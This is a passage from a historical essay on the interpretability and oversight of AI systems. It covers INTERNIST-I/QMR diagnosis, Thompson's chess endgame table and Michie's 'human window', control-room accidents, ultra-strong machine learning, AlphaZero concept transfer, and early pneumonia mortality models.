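The third rule is therefore unsafe, and the builder has to restrict it or buy stronger bags. This kind of proof addresses the problem of prediction because it covers every sequence in which the three rules could fire.

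Where proof was impractical, Rushby wanted harsher tests. He proposed that engineers change the inputs slightly to see whether the advice changed sharply, and run the same case under different policies for conflict resolution. The pump room rules would have failed the second test, since their advice depended on the policy. For critical uses, he recommended abandoning rule-based systems whose rules had no causal model behind them. He cited two systems for diagnosing electrical faults in a satellite. One had 110 handwritten rules, in which a checker found seven problems, and it diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated faults. The other had 75 rules that a program had generated from a model of the circuits. It produced no warnings, diagnosed all 14 faults and took half as long to develop. The test was small, but the result fits Swartout's argument, made with XPLAIN, that builders should write down the reasons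 and derive the rules from them.

Rushby gives a good answer to Parnas where engineers can state the worst acceptable outcome precisely and the system can fail safely. If the loading program produces an unbalanced plan, the checker rejects it and an experienced quartermaster makes another. A missile defence cannot fail safely in this way, because failing to act would let the attack through. Its builders might prove that it would never fire at certain friendly satellites, but a system that never fired at anything would also meet that requirement. The grocery proof also works because the shop knows its heaviest item, whereas SDI's engineers could not know the corresponding facts about Soviet decoys before the battle. Rushby did not claim otherwise. He concluded that software with the strictest requirements should probably behave the least like AI, and so conceded much of what Parnas had said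 about expert systems.

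## INTERNIST-I, QMR and who directs the diagnosis

A hospital doctor with a puzzling patient can usually take an hour or more to review a program's diagnosis, whereas a missile defence would leave people almost no time to review its decisions. The doctor therefore has a chance to catch the program's mistakes before they harm the patient. INTERNIST-I, a program for the whole of internal medicine, ran the diagnosis while the doctor answered its questions. Its builders later changed their minds about how to help the doctor catch mistakes, and in its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), the doctor asked the questions.

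The project began at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s with Jack Myers, a physician famous for solving difficult cases, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls that Pople's first programs imitated his own way of diagnosing, and that people jokingly called the project "Jack in the box". Randolph Miller joined as a medical student in 1973, when the team was giving up its first design, which reasoned from a network of causes. Miller (2010) explains in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that this design's running time grew exponentially with the number of findings in a case. The team replaced it with a simpler method that scored diseases against lists of findings.

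### How INTERNIST-I scored a disease

In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) describe a knowledge base of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings that had taken 15 person-years to build. They estimate that it covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine.

Each disease had a profile listing the findings that occur with it. Every finding on the list carried two numbers. Its evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and its frequency, from 1 to 5, how often patients with the disease have it. A third number, import, applied to the finding in any patient and measured how badly it needs an explanation. The program converted these into points:

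| Value | Finding present and explained (evoking strength) | Finding expected but absent (frequency) | Finding present but unexplained (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

This example scores an invented patient against the program's real profile for alcoholic hepatitis. The patient has been drinking recently (10 points), is tender over the liver (10), has spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin (10), is jaundiced (4) and has lost his appetite (1), for a total of 35. The program subtracts 15 because he lacks the fever that most patients with the disease have, and another 10 because he has a finding of medium importance that the disease doesn't explain, which leaves alcoholic hepatitis with a score of 10.

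That score means little until the program compares it with the scores of competing diseases, and it is hard to decide which diseases compete. A patient can have hepatitis and arthritis together, so a high score for one is no reason to reject the other. INTERNIST-I treated two diseases as competitors if one of them explained every finding in the patient that the other explained. Suppose a patient has jaundice, dark urine and joint pain. One liver disease explains the jaundice and the urine, and another explains only the jaundice. The second explains nothing that the first doesn't, so they compete. Arthritis explains the joint pain, which neither liver disease can, so the patient may have it as well.

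A consultation then ran as follows:

1. The user typed in the findings that were present and absent, in the program's own vocabulary.
2. The program scored every disease that could explain any of them, and picked out the competitors of the top one.
3. If the top disease led its nearest competitor by 90 points or more, the program concluded that the patient had it. The threshold lies just above the 80 points for a finding that proves a disease by itself.
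4. If the lead was smaller, the program asked questions. It sought confirmation of a leader that was 46 to 89 points ahead. When the race was closer, it tried to eliminate competitors or to separate them.
5. After reaching a conclusion, it set aside every finding that the disease could explain and started again on the rest.

The arithmetic is easy to follow, but it makes the effect of a correction hard to predict. If a disease leads by 92 points and an editor raises one evoking strength in a rival's profile from 1 to 2, the rival gains 6 points in a patient with that finding. The lead falls to 86, and the program asks more questions where it used to reach a conclusion, even though the leading disease's profile has not changed.

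Myers's team guarded against this. They kept the knowledge base separate from the diagnostic procedure and did not tune it to improve results on particular cases. A finding went into a profile only if two independent groups had reported it from patients they had seen themselves. When the program missed a confirmed diagnosis, Myers did what he called an "autopsy on the system", but he changed a profile only if the medical literature supplied the missing information. Every two or three years the team reran its whole series of textbook cases. Miller estimates that the known findings for a typical disease change by only 1 to 3% a year, far more slowly than XCON's knowledge had to change to keep up with Digital's catalogue.

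### Nineteen cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*

The journal regularly printed difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, each with a physician's attempted diagnosis and the pathologists' diagnosis. The team reviewed 42 cases from 1969, a year it had never used for testing, and kept the 19 in which the knowledge base included every major diagnosis. INTERNIST-I received only the findings available to the physician who discussed the case. The 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses.

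| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital's own clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses offered | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 58% of the diagnoses, against 65% for the clinicians who had treated the patients and 81% for the discussants. It also offered slightly fewer wrong diagnoses than either group. These results are impressive for a program that adds up rough scores, but the selection of cases helped it. INTERNIST-I cannot name a disease it has no profile for, and the 23 of 42 cases that involved such a disease were left out. Doctors have to diagnose those cases too. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

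INTERNIST-I's most common error, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. Once the program had concluded a diagnosis, it used that disease to explain any finding on the disease's profile. But the profiles mixed the results of a disease with the conditions that lead to it. In one case, the program diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by liver failure, and treated it as the explanation for the patient's low blood potassium. Low potassium helps to bring on the disturbance, so a doctor would have looked for a separate cause. The program did not, and it could not reopen a conclusion when later evidence contradicted it.

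Miller and colleagues call INTERNIST-I's handling of explanation "shallow". During a consultation it printed the findings it was considering, those it was disregarding, and the diseases it was trying to separate. Unlike MYCIN, which could name the rule behind a question, INTERNIST-I could only show that a disease matched a list, which isn't how a doctor justifies a diagnosis. It had no way to represent the order in which symptoms appeared, and it confused a stomach compressed by the pancreas with one compressed by the liver. It also counted related findings twice. A raised level of one form of bilirubin in the blood usually puts bilirubin in the urine too, but the program added separate points for each finding to every disease that could explain it. The physicians who wrote MYCIN's rules had the same difficulty with evidence that wasn't independent.

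### The argument against the Greek Oracle

The team split in the mid-1980s over how to proceed. Pople wanted to improve the program's reasoning with a new design, CADUCEUS, which was meant to correct the faults that the 19 cases had exposed by representing causes, timing and severity. Myers found that the medical literature rarely recorded such details in a usable form. He had already spent about ten years on the existing profiles and remarked that he didn't have another person-century left to build the new ones. Miller and Myers kept the existing knowledge base and changed how doctors used it.

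Miller and Fred Masarie, a physician who had become his partner in writing QMR, explained this change in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990). They argued that the early builders, themselves included, had chosen too ambitious a model of what a diagnostic program should do, and that this partly explained why so few doctors had accepted such programs. In this model, which they called the "Greek Oracle", the doctor gives the program the whole case and waits for its answer.

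According to Miller's later history, an INTERNIST-I consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, during which the doctor translated the patient's record into the program's vocabulary, typed it in and watched the program work. This effort made sense only if the doctor had no idea what was wrong, but the team came to see that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard. More often they are stuck on one point, such as which test would settle a suspicion or what else could cause two findings that don't fit. The program could not quickly answer such a small question. It also made poor use of the doctor, who had seen the patient and could recognise an absurd suggestion. Miller came to regard the intelligent user as the most important component of computer-assisted diagnosis.

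The argument is persuasive about time, but it is harder to assess as an explanation of why doctors stayed away, because INTERNIST-I had other handicaps. Its builders judged it not reliable enough for patients, and only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could run it directly. A doctor could have rejected it for either reason without objecting to the passive role.

### QMR as a set of tools

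QMR ran on an ordinary personal computer and answered in seconds to a few minutes. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes the redesign as much more interactive and user-controlled. The doctor could use the same disease profiles at three levels.

At the simplest level, QMR was an electronic textbook. A doctor could ask for the most common findings in a disease, or for the history and examination findings that would best confirm a suspicion of lupus. At the middle level, QMR combined several entries. Given fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, it produced a ranked list of 135 possibilities headed by subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. At the third level, QMR could still analyze a full case as INTERNIST-I had.

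One of QMR's tools reversed the roles in the old consultation by having the doctor propose a diagnosis. QMR then listed the patient's findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were absent, and those that nobody had checked yet. These lists are better for inspection than a trace of the program's scoring, because the doctor can compare each item with the patient or a textbook without knowing how QMR would have ranked the disease. But a doctor who hasn't thought of the right disease still needs the ranked list, despite its faults.

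Physicians also needed training to direct QMR. Before it went on sale, the team taught it at the annual meetings of the American College of Physicians, in tutorials lasting three half-days. Even highly capable clinicians could not use it productively after a one-hour lecture. They had to enter their own problems with an experienced user beside them. Miller suspects that QMR's sales eventually faltered because the company that bought it did not train customers well enough. QMR is no longer sold. It left the doctor in charge but did not achieve lasting use in practice either, which weakens the claim that the oracle model was the main obstacle.

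### Did steering cost accuracy?

*Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (Berner and colleagues, 1994), the best-known test of these programs, compared the lists of diagnoses that QMR, Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel produced for 105 difficult cases based on real patients. Ten expert clinicians wrote the cases and drew up their own lists of reasonable diagnoses. Depending on the program, the correct diagnosis was on the program's list in 52 to 71% of cases, and no program was best on every measure. Only 19 to 37% of the diagnoses on an average list were relevant, and the programs suggested fewer than half of those the experts had thought reasonable. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered but then accepted as relevant.

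Those results make the programs better suited to assisting a physician than to deciding the diagnosis. A physician who can discard most of the list may gain two useful ideas from it, but someone who accepts the list as the answer will often be misled. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs for physicians who can tell which suggestions to discard.

QMR's results also depend heavily on what the doctor enters. At a teaching hospital in Calgary, two physicians who knew QMR but were not experts in it independently entered 154 cases, using only what was known when the patient was referred. The correct diagnosis was among QMR's first five for 40% of one physician's entries and 36% of the other's. For a woman with fever, nausea and abdominal pain, the program listed more than 200 diseases and ranked the correct one, an abscess near the ovary, 156th. QMR had the least information to work with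 when symptoms were early and vague, which is when a doctor most needs suggestions.

These results don't show that giving the user control made the program less accurate. QMR inherited INTERNIST-I's knowledge, the studies didn't run the two programs on the same cases, and counting correct diagnoses on a list doesn't measure what the doctor does with it. In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) criticized most earlier research on this last point, because it had tested the computer without clinicians as users. In their own trial, clinicians consulted two such systems directly, and their diagnoses improved modestly. In another experiment, physicians using QMR did significantly better on the easier cases and on those for which the program could supply better information. The most likely drawback of user control was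 therefore the time and training it required of doctors. The main limits on accuracy were the knowledge base and the available information about the patient.

### Diagnosing alone or reporting to a doctor

Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, have removed the need to translate a case into terms from a list of 3,550 standard findings. They have also revived the "oracle" approach, in which the program directs the diagnosis instead of the physician. In 2025 Microsoft researchers led by Harsha Nori tested a system called MAI-DxO on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, from the same series as the 19 used to test INTERNIST-I. One language model simulates a panel of doctors with different jobs, such as proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and looking for contrary evidence. The system works without a physician, starting from a short summary and requesting each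 further finding or test from a second model, which has the case file and provides only what is requested.

With OpenAI's model o3, MAI-DxO named the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases, and in 85.5% when the researchers configured it for maximum accuracy. Practising generalist physicians averaged 20% on the same kind of task, and their tests cost more: those ordered by the 80% version cost about a fifth less. However, the physicians had to work without colleagues, search engines or reference works. In 1982 the discussants in the published cases, who had a better chance to prepare, beat both INTERNIST-I and the hospital's clinicians. The cases are also selected for difficulty and for having a definite answer, so they can't be used to estimate how often the system would pursue a rare disease in someone with an ordinary complaint.

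Google's g-AMIE, also from 2025, interviews the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. Afterwards it sends a summary with a proposed diagnosis and plan to a primary care physician, who doesn't have to be present during the interview. The physician can edit all of this and remains responsible for it. Google's researchers compared g-AMIE with two groups working under the same restriction, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and one of primary care physicians, using 60 scenarios performed by patient actors. Blinded evaluators rated g-AMIE's interviews, summaries and proposals above those of both groups, and its supervised process also led to better decisions. Supervision took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in earlier work.

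The comparison probably favours the system. Doctors and nurses don't normally question a patient while withholding all advice, and the researchers acknowledge that their set-up likely underestimates what clinicians can do. The time saving is based on a comparison with a different study. The result also doesn't show that supervision made the system safer than it would have been alone, since the other groups were supervised too.

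The physician who supervises g-AMIE makes the final decision but has less control over the inquiry than a QMR user had. INTERNIST-I questioned a doctor who had examined the patient and could notice a missing question, whereas g-AMIE questions the patient and the physician reads the result. If g-AMIE never asks about a recent journey, its summary may still look complete. The reasons it gives for its proposal may also not be what produced it. The physician can go back to the patient, but doing so uses some of the time the arrangement was meant to save.

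## Chess endgame tables and Michie's case for giving up performance

A doctor who doubted one of QMR's suggestions could check its lists against the patient or a textbook. In 1977 two chess masters played against a program whose moves contradicted what they had learned, and its author could not give them a reason for any of the moves. The episode interested Donald Michie, an AI researcher who used chess to warn about defence systems. In *The Creative Computer* (1984), he and Rory Johnston used it to argue more broadly that designers should give up some of a computer's performance to keep it understandable.

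### Four million positions

At a computing conference in Toronto, Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program that played a single chess ending, king and queen against king and rook. With best play, the side with the queen wins from all but a few starting positions. Thompson had no complete set of rules for the ending, so he had a computer work out the best move in each of the roughly four million possible positions and store the answers in a table.

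A rough count shows where that number comes from. Four pieces can stand on 64 squares in 64 × 63 × 62 × 61 ways, or about 15.2 million. Because this ending has no pawns, a position and its mirror image require the same play, so it is enough to count the positions with a given king in one quarter of the board. That gives 16 × 63 × 62 × 61, or about 3.8 million. The exact total depends on details such as whether the table leaves out illegal positions and lists each arrangement once for each player's turn.

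Thompson's computer worked backwards from the end of the game. The usual form of this method, with White holding the queen, goes as follows:

1. Mark every position that White has already won, by checkmate or by safely capturing the rook.
2. Mark every position with White to move in which at least one move leads to a marked position.
3. Mark every position with Black to move in which all the legal moves lead to marked positions.
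4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing new, and record the round in which each position received its mark.

The round number shows how far away the win is. White chooses the move that leads to the lowest number and Black the move that leads to the highest. Michie and Johnston compare the method to the way a schoolchild might avoid calculating square roots. Squaring a number is easy, so the child squares every number that could come up, writes down the results, and looks up the roots when needed.

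Thompson invited Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, to play the queen's side against the table. Chess masters can ordinarily win this ending against anyone. Berliner and Day failed to win despite many attempts, although every position they reached was still winning. Players learn to keep the king and rook together in this ending because the rook needs the king's protection. The program repeatedly separated them because that postponed defeat longest.

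The two masters, Berliner and Day, wanted to know the program's strategy, but the only answer to every question was that the move was in the table. That answer was complete in one sense, since no other move would have held out longer, and Thompson could also have printed how long Black would survive after each alternative. Neither would have told the masters what to aim for. Michie and Johnston wanted answers such as "White must drive the enemy king to the edge of the board", which a player can apply to positions he has never seen.

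Thompson's table makes prediction easy for anyone who has a copy. Correcting it is harder, because the computer worked out each entry assuming best play afterwards. If an engineer replaced White's move in one position with a slower one, the recorded distances for many earlier positions would be wrong.

Michie and Johnston attribute the masters' failure to the way people play chess. According to the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, masters rarely look more than six or seven half-moves ahead and consider perhaps thirty positions. They rely instead on a huge store of familiar patterns. They are very good at remembering a position after a brief glimpse, but lose this ability when the pieces are arranged at random. The table's defence contained none of the patterns that Berliner and Day knew. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two players at one event, who had apparently not studied the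 table's play beforehand.

### The human window

Thompson also wrote Belle, which played complete games by searching a tree of several million possible future positions for each move. Michie and Johnston report that it could easily beat 499 of every 500 chess players in the world. Unlike the table, such a program can answer "why?" in detail by printing its whole tree, but nobody could use the answer. Michie and Johnston estimate that a person makes about 18 mental discriminations a second and holds about seven items in short-term memory. At one discrimination per position, a person would need more than 15 hours to read a million positions, and would have forgotten nearly all of them by the end.

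A table needs a great deal of memory and very little calculation, while a search needs the reverse. The table gives too little information to explain its answer, and the search gives too much. Between these extremes is a narrow band in which a program's storage and calculation are both on a human scale. Michie and Johnston call this band the human window and argue that people can follow only the programs inside it. They treat a program's power separately, so a program outside the window may be strong or weak.

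Michie and Johnston thought that the program itself had to store its knowledge as concepts that people already use, and that rule-based expert systems such as MYCIN were a good start. They did not think that designers could solve the problem by adding explanations to a finished program. They compared putting a user-friendly front end on a very complex program to handing out telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower, which the curvature of the earth hides however good the telescope is.

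Not every program had to meet this standard. If a program schedules jobs better than a human project director, the director may be content to leave it as a black box. Michie and Johnston wanted an "open box" where a problem is so difficult that people and machines must solve it together, and where lives or the economy depend on the answer. They also suggested that factory robots should communicate by synthesized voice, so that supervisors could listen for trouble. They wrote that society might in future refuse to certify an important computer system if nobody could understand its strategies, much as it refuses to certify an unsafe car.

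XCON shows a difficulty with relying on rules to keep a program within the human window. An engineer could read any one of its rules but could not keep 6,200 of them in mind or work out how they would interact. A program can therefore grow beyond the human window even if every part of it stays readable. Michie and Johnston give no method for calculating the window's limits, so a builder could not use the concept to decide when a rule base had become too large.

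MYCIN is also an awkward example for them because it never went into clinical use. They contrast it with a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could not explain its advice. Doctors kept using that program, though only because higher authorities pressed them to.

### What performance would buyers give up?

Michie and Johnston conclude that "performance must be sacrificed for the sake of transparency". They consider this loss acceptable because machines, unlike people, keep getting cheaper.

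This argument works well if the sacrifice is computing time or memory. A program that reasons with human concepts may need ten times as much of either, but cheaper hardware will soon make up for that. Performance can also mean the quality of the answers. If a transparent medical program misses diagnoses that an opaque one would have found, cheaper hardware won't recover them. Michie and Johnston don't distinguish between these two sacrifices, and their economic argument covers only the first. Researchers later ran experiments with interpretable models to find out how much answer quality is lost.

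They call the opposing view "technomorphic". Its supporters point out that machines and brains have such different strengths that the best method for one will rarely suit the other. Forecasting programs solve partial differential equations that meteorologists can't solve in their heads, and the public wants the better forecast. Anatoly Karpov, then the world chess champion, could not search a million positions, but the technomorph sees no reason to build the same defect into a program.

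The case for using Thompson's table is stronger than Michie and Johnston make it. An engineer can check the table without understanding its strategy, with a short program that compares each entry with the positions one move later. Rushby likewise proposed that engineers check an aircraft's loading plan instead of the planner's reasoning. Human concepts can also be wrong or too crude. If the program had always kept its king and rook together, its moves would all have been easy to explain, but it would sometimes have lost sooner. Human experts don't set a high standard for transparency either, since the physicians behind MYCIN's rules often could not justify them.

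These points carry most weight when someone can check the answer independently and nobody has to intervene. Michie and Johnston worry more about other situations. They imagine an automated factory, transport network or defence system that suddenly does the equivalent of separating its king and rook, leaving two supervisors to decide whether it is malfunctioning. If its decisions come from a table, asking again produces the same answer. The supervisors may then allow a real fault to continue or override an excellent decision, and Berliner and Day's experience suggests that expertise might not help them tell the difference.

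Michie and Johnston wanted the officer in charge of air defence to be able to ask a warning system why it had reported incoming missiles. Parnas doubted that anyone could make such software trustworthy at all. For less extreme cases, Michie and Johnston make a good argument for giving supervisors reasons they can challenge, but it does not show that every part of the program must work at a scale people can follow. Where a simple independent check exists, it may give supervisors all the information they need.

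### Accidents in control rooms

Michie and Johnston open their chapter with the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A small valve stuck and cut off the secondary cooling water, and the reactor core began to overheat. A relief valve then stuck open and released radioactive water and steam. Between 100 and 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes. President Carter's commission, as they quote it, blamed "inappropriate operator action" for turning the incident into a serious accident, and attributed the operators' actions to confusion. A committee chaired by Thomas Malone found that the operators faced so many displays, warning lights and print-outs that they could not identify faults or choose the right response.

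Michie and Johnston take the accident to demonstrate the danger of programs that give too much information. It does show that people make mistakes when they have more information than they can take in. But in their account the operators needed to know what was happening in the plant, not why a program had chosen a strategy. Designers could have helped them by grouping the alarms and putting the important ones first, without changing how any program reasoned. Michie and Johnston consider this kind of front-end improvement inadequate for complex programs.

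Their example of a Dutch steel mill is more relevant. In 1975 Estel Hoogovens installed a highly automated rolling mill at IJmuiden, and output fell. The operators did not fully understand the theory behind the control programs, so they stood back, intervened too late, and sometimes left the control positions unmanned. The new design had also enclosed the steel, so they couldn't see what they were rolling. Consultants from the British Steel Corporation blamed the interface design. They wanted displays that would help operators understand the automation's decisions as well as the state of the mill.

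The book also describes how an American command centre issued three false warnings of a Soviet missile attack within eight months in 1979 and 1980. One happened because an operator had loaded a tape meant for exercises, another because a single integrated circuit had failed, and the third apparently because someone had tried to reproduce that failure as a test. The faults lay in the data and equipment, not in a program's reasoning. A system that could show where its data came from might have helped, although staff cancelled all three alerts within minutes.

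The three cases support the claim that people intervene badly when they can't tell what a machine is doing, but they are poor evidence that a program's structure is to blame. To test that, researchers would have to give operators two controllers that perform equally well and have equally good displays but reach decisions differently. They could then introduce faults and compare how well the operators coped. Thompson's table is better evidence for the structural claim, because no display could have shown Berliner and Day a plan that the table did not contain.

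### Weak, strong and ultra-strong learning

Four years after the book, Michie proposed a standard that depends on what people can do, whatever the structure of the program. Researchers in machine learning mostly judged a program by the accuracy of its predictions, which is easy to measure. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) notes that they neglected comprehensibility, which is harder to measure, and that this ended up favouring statistical methods over symbolic ones. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out Michie's three criteria, each of which includes the one before:

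- **Weak:** the system's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- **Strong:** it also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** it also teaches users what it has learned, so that they perform better than someone who studied only the training data.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that the ultra-strong criterion makes explanation an empirical question. Builders can no longer assume that people will understand a program because they can read its rules. That assumption had already failed in chess. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) recount in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that early researchers had programs learn decision trees that classified endgame positions by the number of moves to a win. Decision trees are symbolic, and a person can follow them branch by branch, but these were so complex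 that chess experts had difficulty understanding them.

Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues ran the first experimental test of the ultra-strong criterion in 2018. They defined a rule's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new, randomly chosen cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reproduces this definition. The rules in the test came from inductive logic programming, a method that derives logical rules from examples and background knowledge.

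The participants had to learn a relational concept, meaning one that depends on how things are connected, as "grandparent" does. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, they could not reliably work out the concept from the examples alone, but could apply the program's definition to new cases. This shows that a machine-learned rule can teach people something, but not that people could predict or correct a large system made of such rules.

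### When a correct rule makes people worse

Ai and colleagues, who included Muggleton and Schmid, asked whether a correct rule could also do harm. Their program learned how the first player can win at noughts and crosses. It used the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In plain words, it learned these rules:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
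- To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can win in two.

In three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, the rules had no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the German schoolchildren in one trial received more information than they could absorb. The researchers therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players occupy nine territories on three islands and win by holding either a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The moves and winning combinations are the same as in noughts and crosses, but the researchers expected the new appearance to make players less likely to draw on their experience of the old game.

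Participants first chose moves in 15 positions, five for each length of win. They then practised on nine more and saw the correct answer each time. One group also received explanations in words and pictures, based on the program's rules, of why the right move won and the wrong one didn't. Everyone then took a second test on the original 15 positions, rotated or reflected. The main comparison used 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, and left out those whose first scores were unusually high or low.

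The explanations helped with two-move wins, where the two groups had started level but the group with explanations did better after training (*p* = 0.028). The explanations made no detectable difference to one-move wins. On three-move wins, the group that received explanations scored lower after training than before (*p* = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window". The name recalls the human window, but this window has edges that they try to calculate. One edge depends on how many rules a learner might have to consider. Their program could choose among four templates for a clause. Each clause has up to three places to fill, and there were two basic ideas to put in them, making a move and counting pairs. That gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possible clauses, so a strategy of *n* clauses is one of 32ⁿ possibilities:

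| Clauses in the strategy | Possible strategies | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | The most that the online participants could describe |
| 4 | About 1 million | The most that a group of students could describe |
| 7 | About 34 billion | The full rule for winning in three moves |

At the other edge, a rule is unlikely to help if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem without it. This would explain the result for one-move wins, where the rule is only to look for a winning move, which players were already doing.

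The theory fits the results, but the researchers estimated the limits of two and four clauses from the participants' own written descriptions of their strategies, so the experiment can't independently confirm them. The sample was also tiny, with seven students in the main comparison who received explanations and two who didn't. The decline on three-move wins is reasonable evidence that an accurate explanation can make people perform worse, but it comes from one group playing one simple game. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching complicated strategies in smaller steps.

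Other researchers have since applied Michie's standard to explanations that language models write. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that these explanations are not yet good enough to teach people a strategy for active learning.

### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

Berliner and Day had to learn what they could from the table's moves during play. Almost half a century later, researchers tried to select moves by AlphaZero from which chess champions could learn. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search of possible continuations, and neither part contains a written explanation of the program's play.

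AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that its network had come to represent many familiar chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for unfamiliar ones in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass on to another, and searched for such concepts in several steps:

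1. Choose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, prefer different moves.
2. In each position, compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with worse lines that it considered.
3. Find a vector, a list of weights on the network's internal values, that gives the preferred line a higher score than the worse ones at each step. Keep the sum of the absolute weights as small as possible, so that the vector uses only what it needs. This vector represents a candidate concept.
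4. Find other positions in which the same vector separates good lines from bad ones.
5. Train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and test it on the rest. Discard the concept if the weaker version doesn't learn from it.
6. Keep the concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games describe the vector more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games do.

The test in step 5 eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and step 6 eliminated 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000.

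The researchers then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last test at random. They never named or described the concepts.

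| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The published table gives the last score as 7 out of 15, but the reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 out of 16. Together the grandmasters improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

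In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, which justifies the apparent loss of time. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

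Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which is all the evidence supports. They had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other positions. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to look for strange moves in general. The researchers acknowledge this, but think players this strong are less susceptible to it.

The average gain is also less certain than the published standard error suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, the published numbers of gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would still be more than twice the standard error.

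A puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the players could predict the program. The four grandmasters, among the best players in the world, improved from 25% to 46% but still failed to predict its move in more than half of the final puzzles. They received examples but no symbolic statement of the concept, so the study does not meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion as he defined it.

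The study does weaken the claim that making a program transparent must reduce its performance. To teach the grandmasters, the researchers put the extra work into finding the few concepts that another player could learn, without simplifying or weakening AlphaZero. They warn that their verbal descriptions of even these concepts may miss part of what AlphaZero's moves have in common.

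## Pneumonia risk models and the asthma rule

Michie and Johnston wanted designers to give up some performance for transparency, but they had no figures for how much worse the answers would be. In the mid-1990s, a medical project centred on Pittsburgh faced this choice with an expert system learned from data. Its members had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and they rejected the most accurate kind because nobody could read it. Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's first designers, and Greg Cooper, who had helped to test MYCIN's certainty factors, were both on the team.

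### Choosing whom to send home

Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, at a cost of over three billion dollars. The project aimed to identify as many patients as possible who could safely recover at home, which would be cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis et al., 1997) compared eight methods for identifying these patients.

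The team used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. Each record contained 46 findings, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The team fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One method was logistic regression, which multiplies each finding by a weight and adds up the results. Others included a neural network, a program that learned "if–then" rules, and a method that looked up the 400 most similar past patients. The smallest model used nine findings and ten numbers, few enough for a doctor to work through on paper. The neural network used all 46 findings and about 600 weights.

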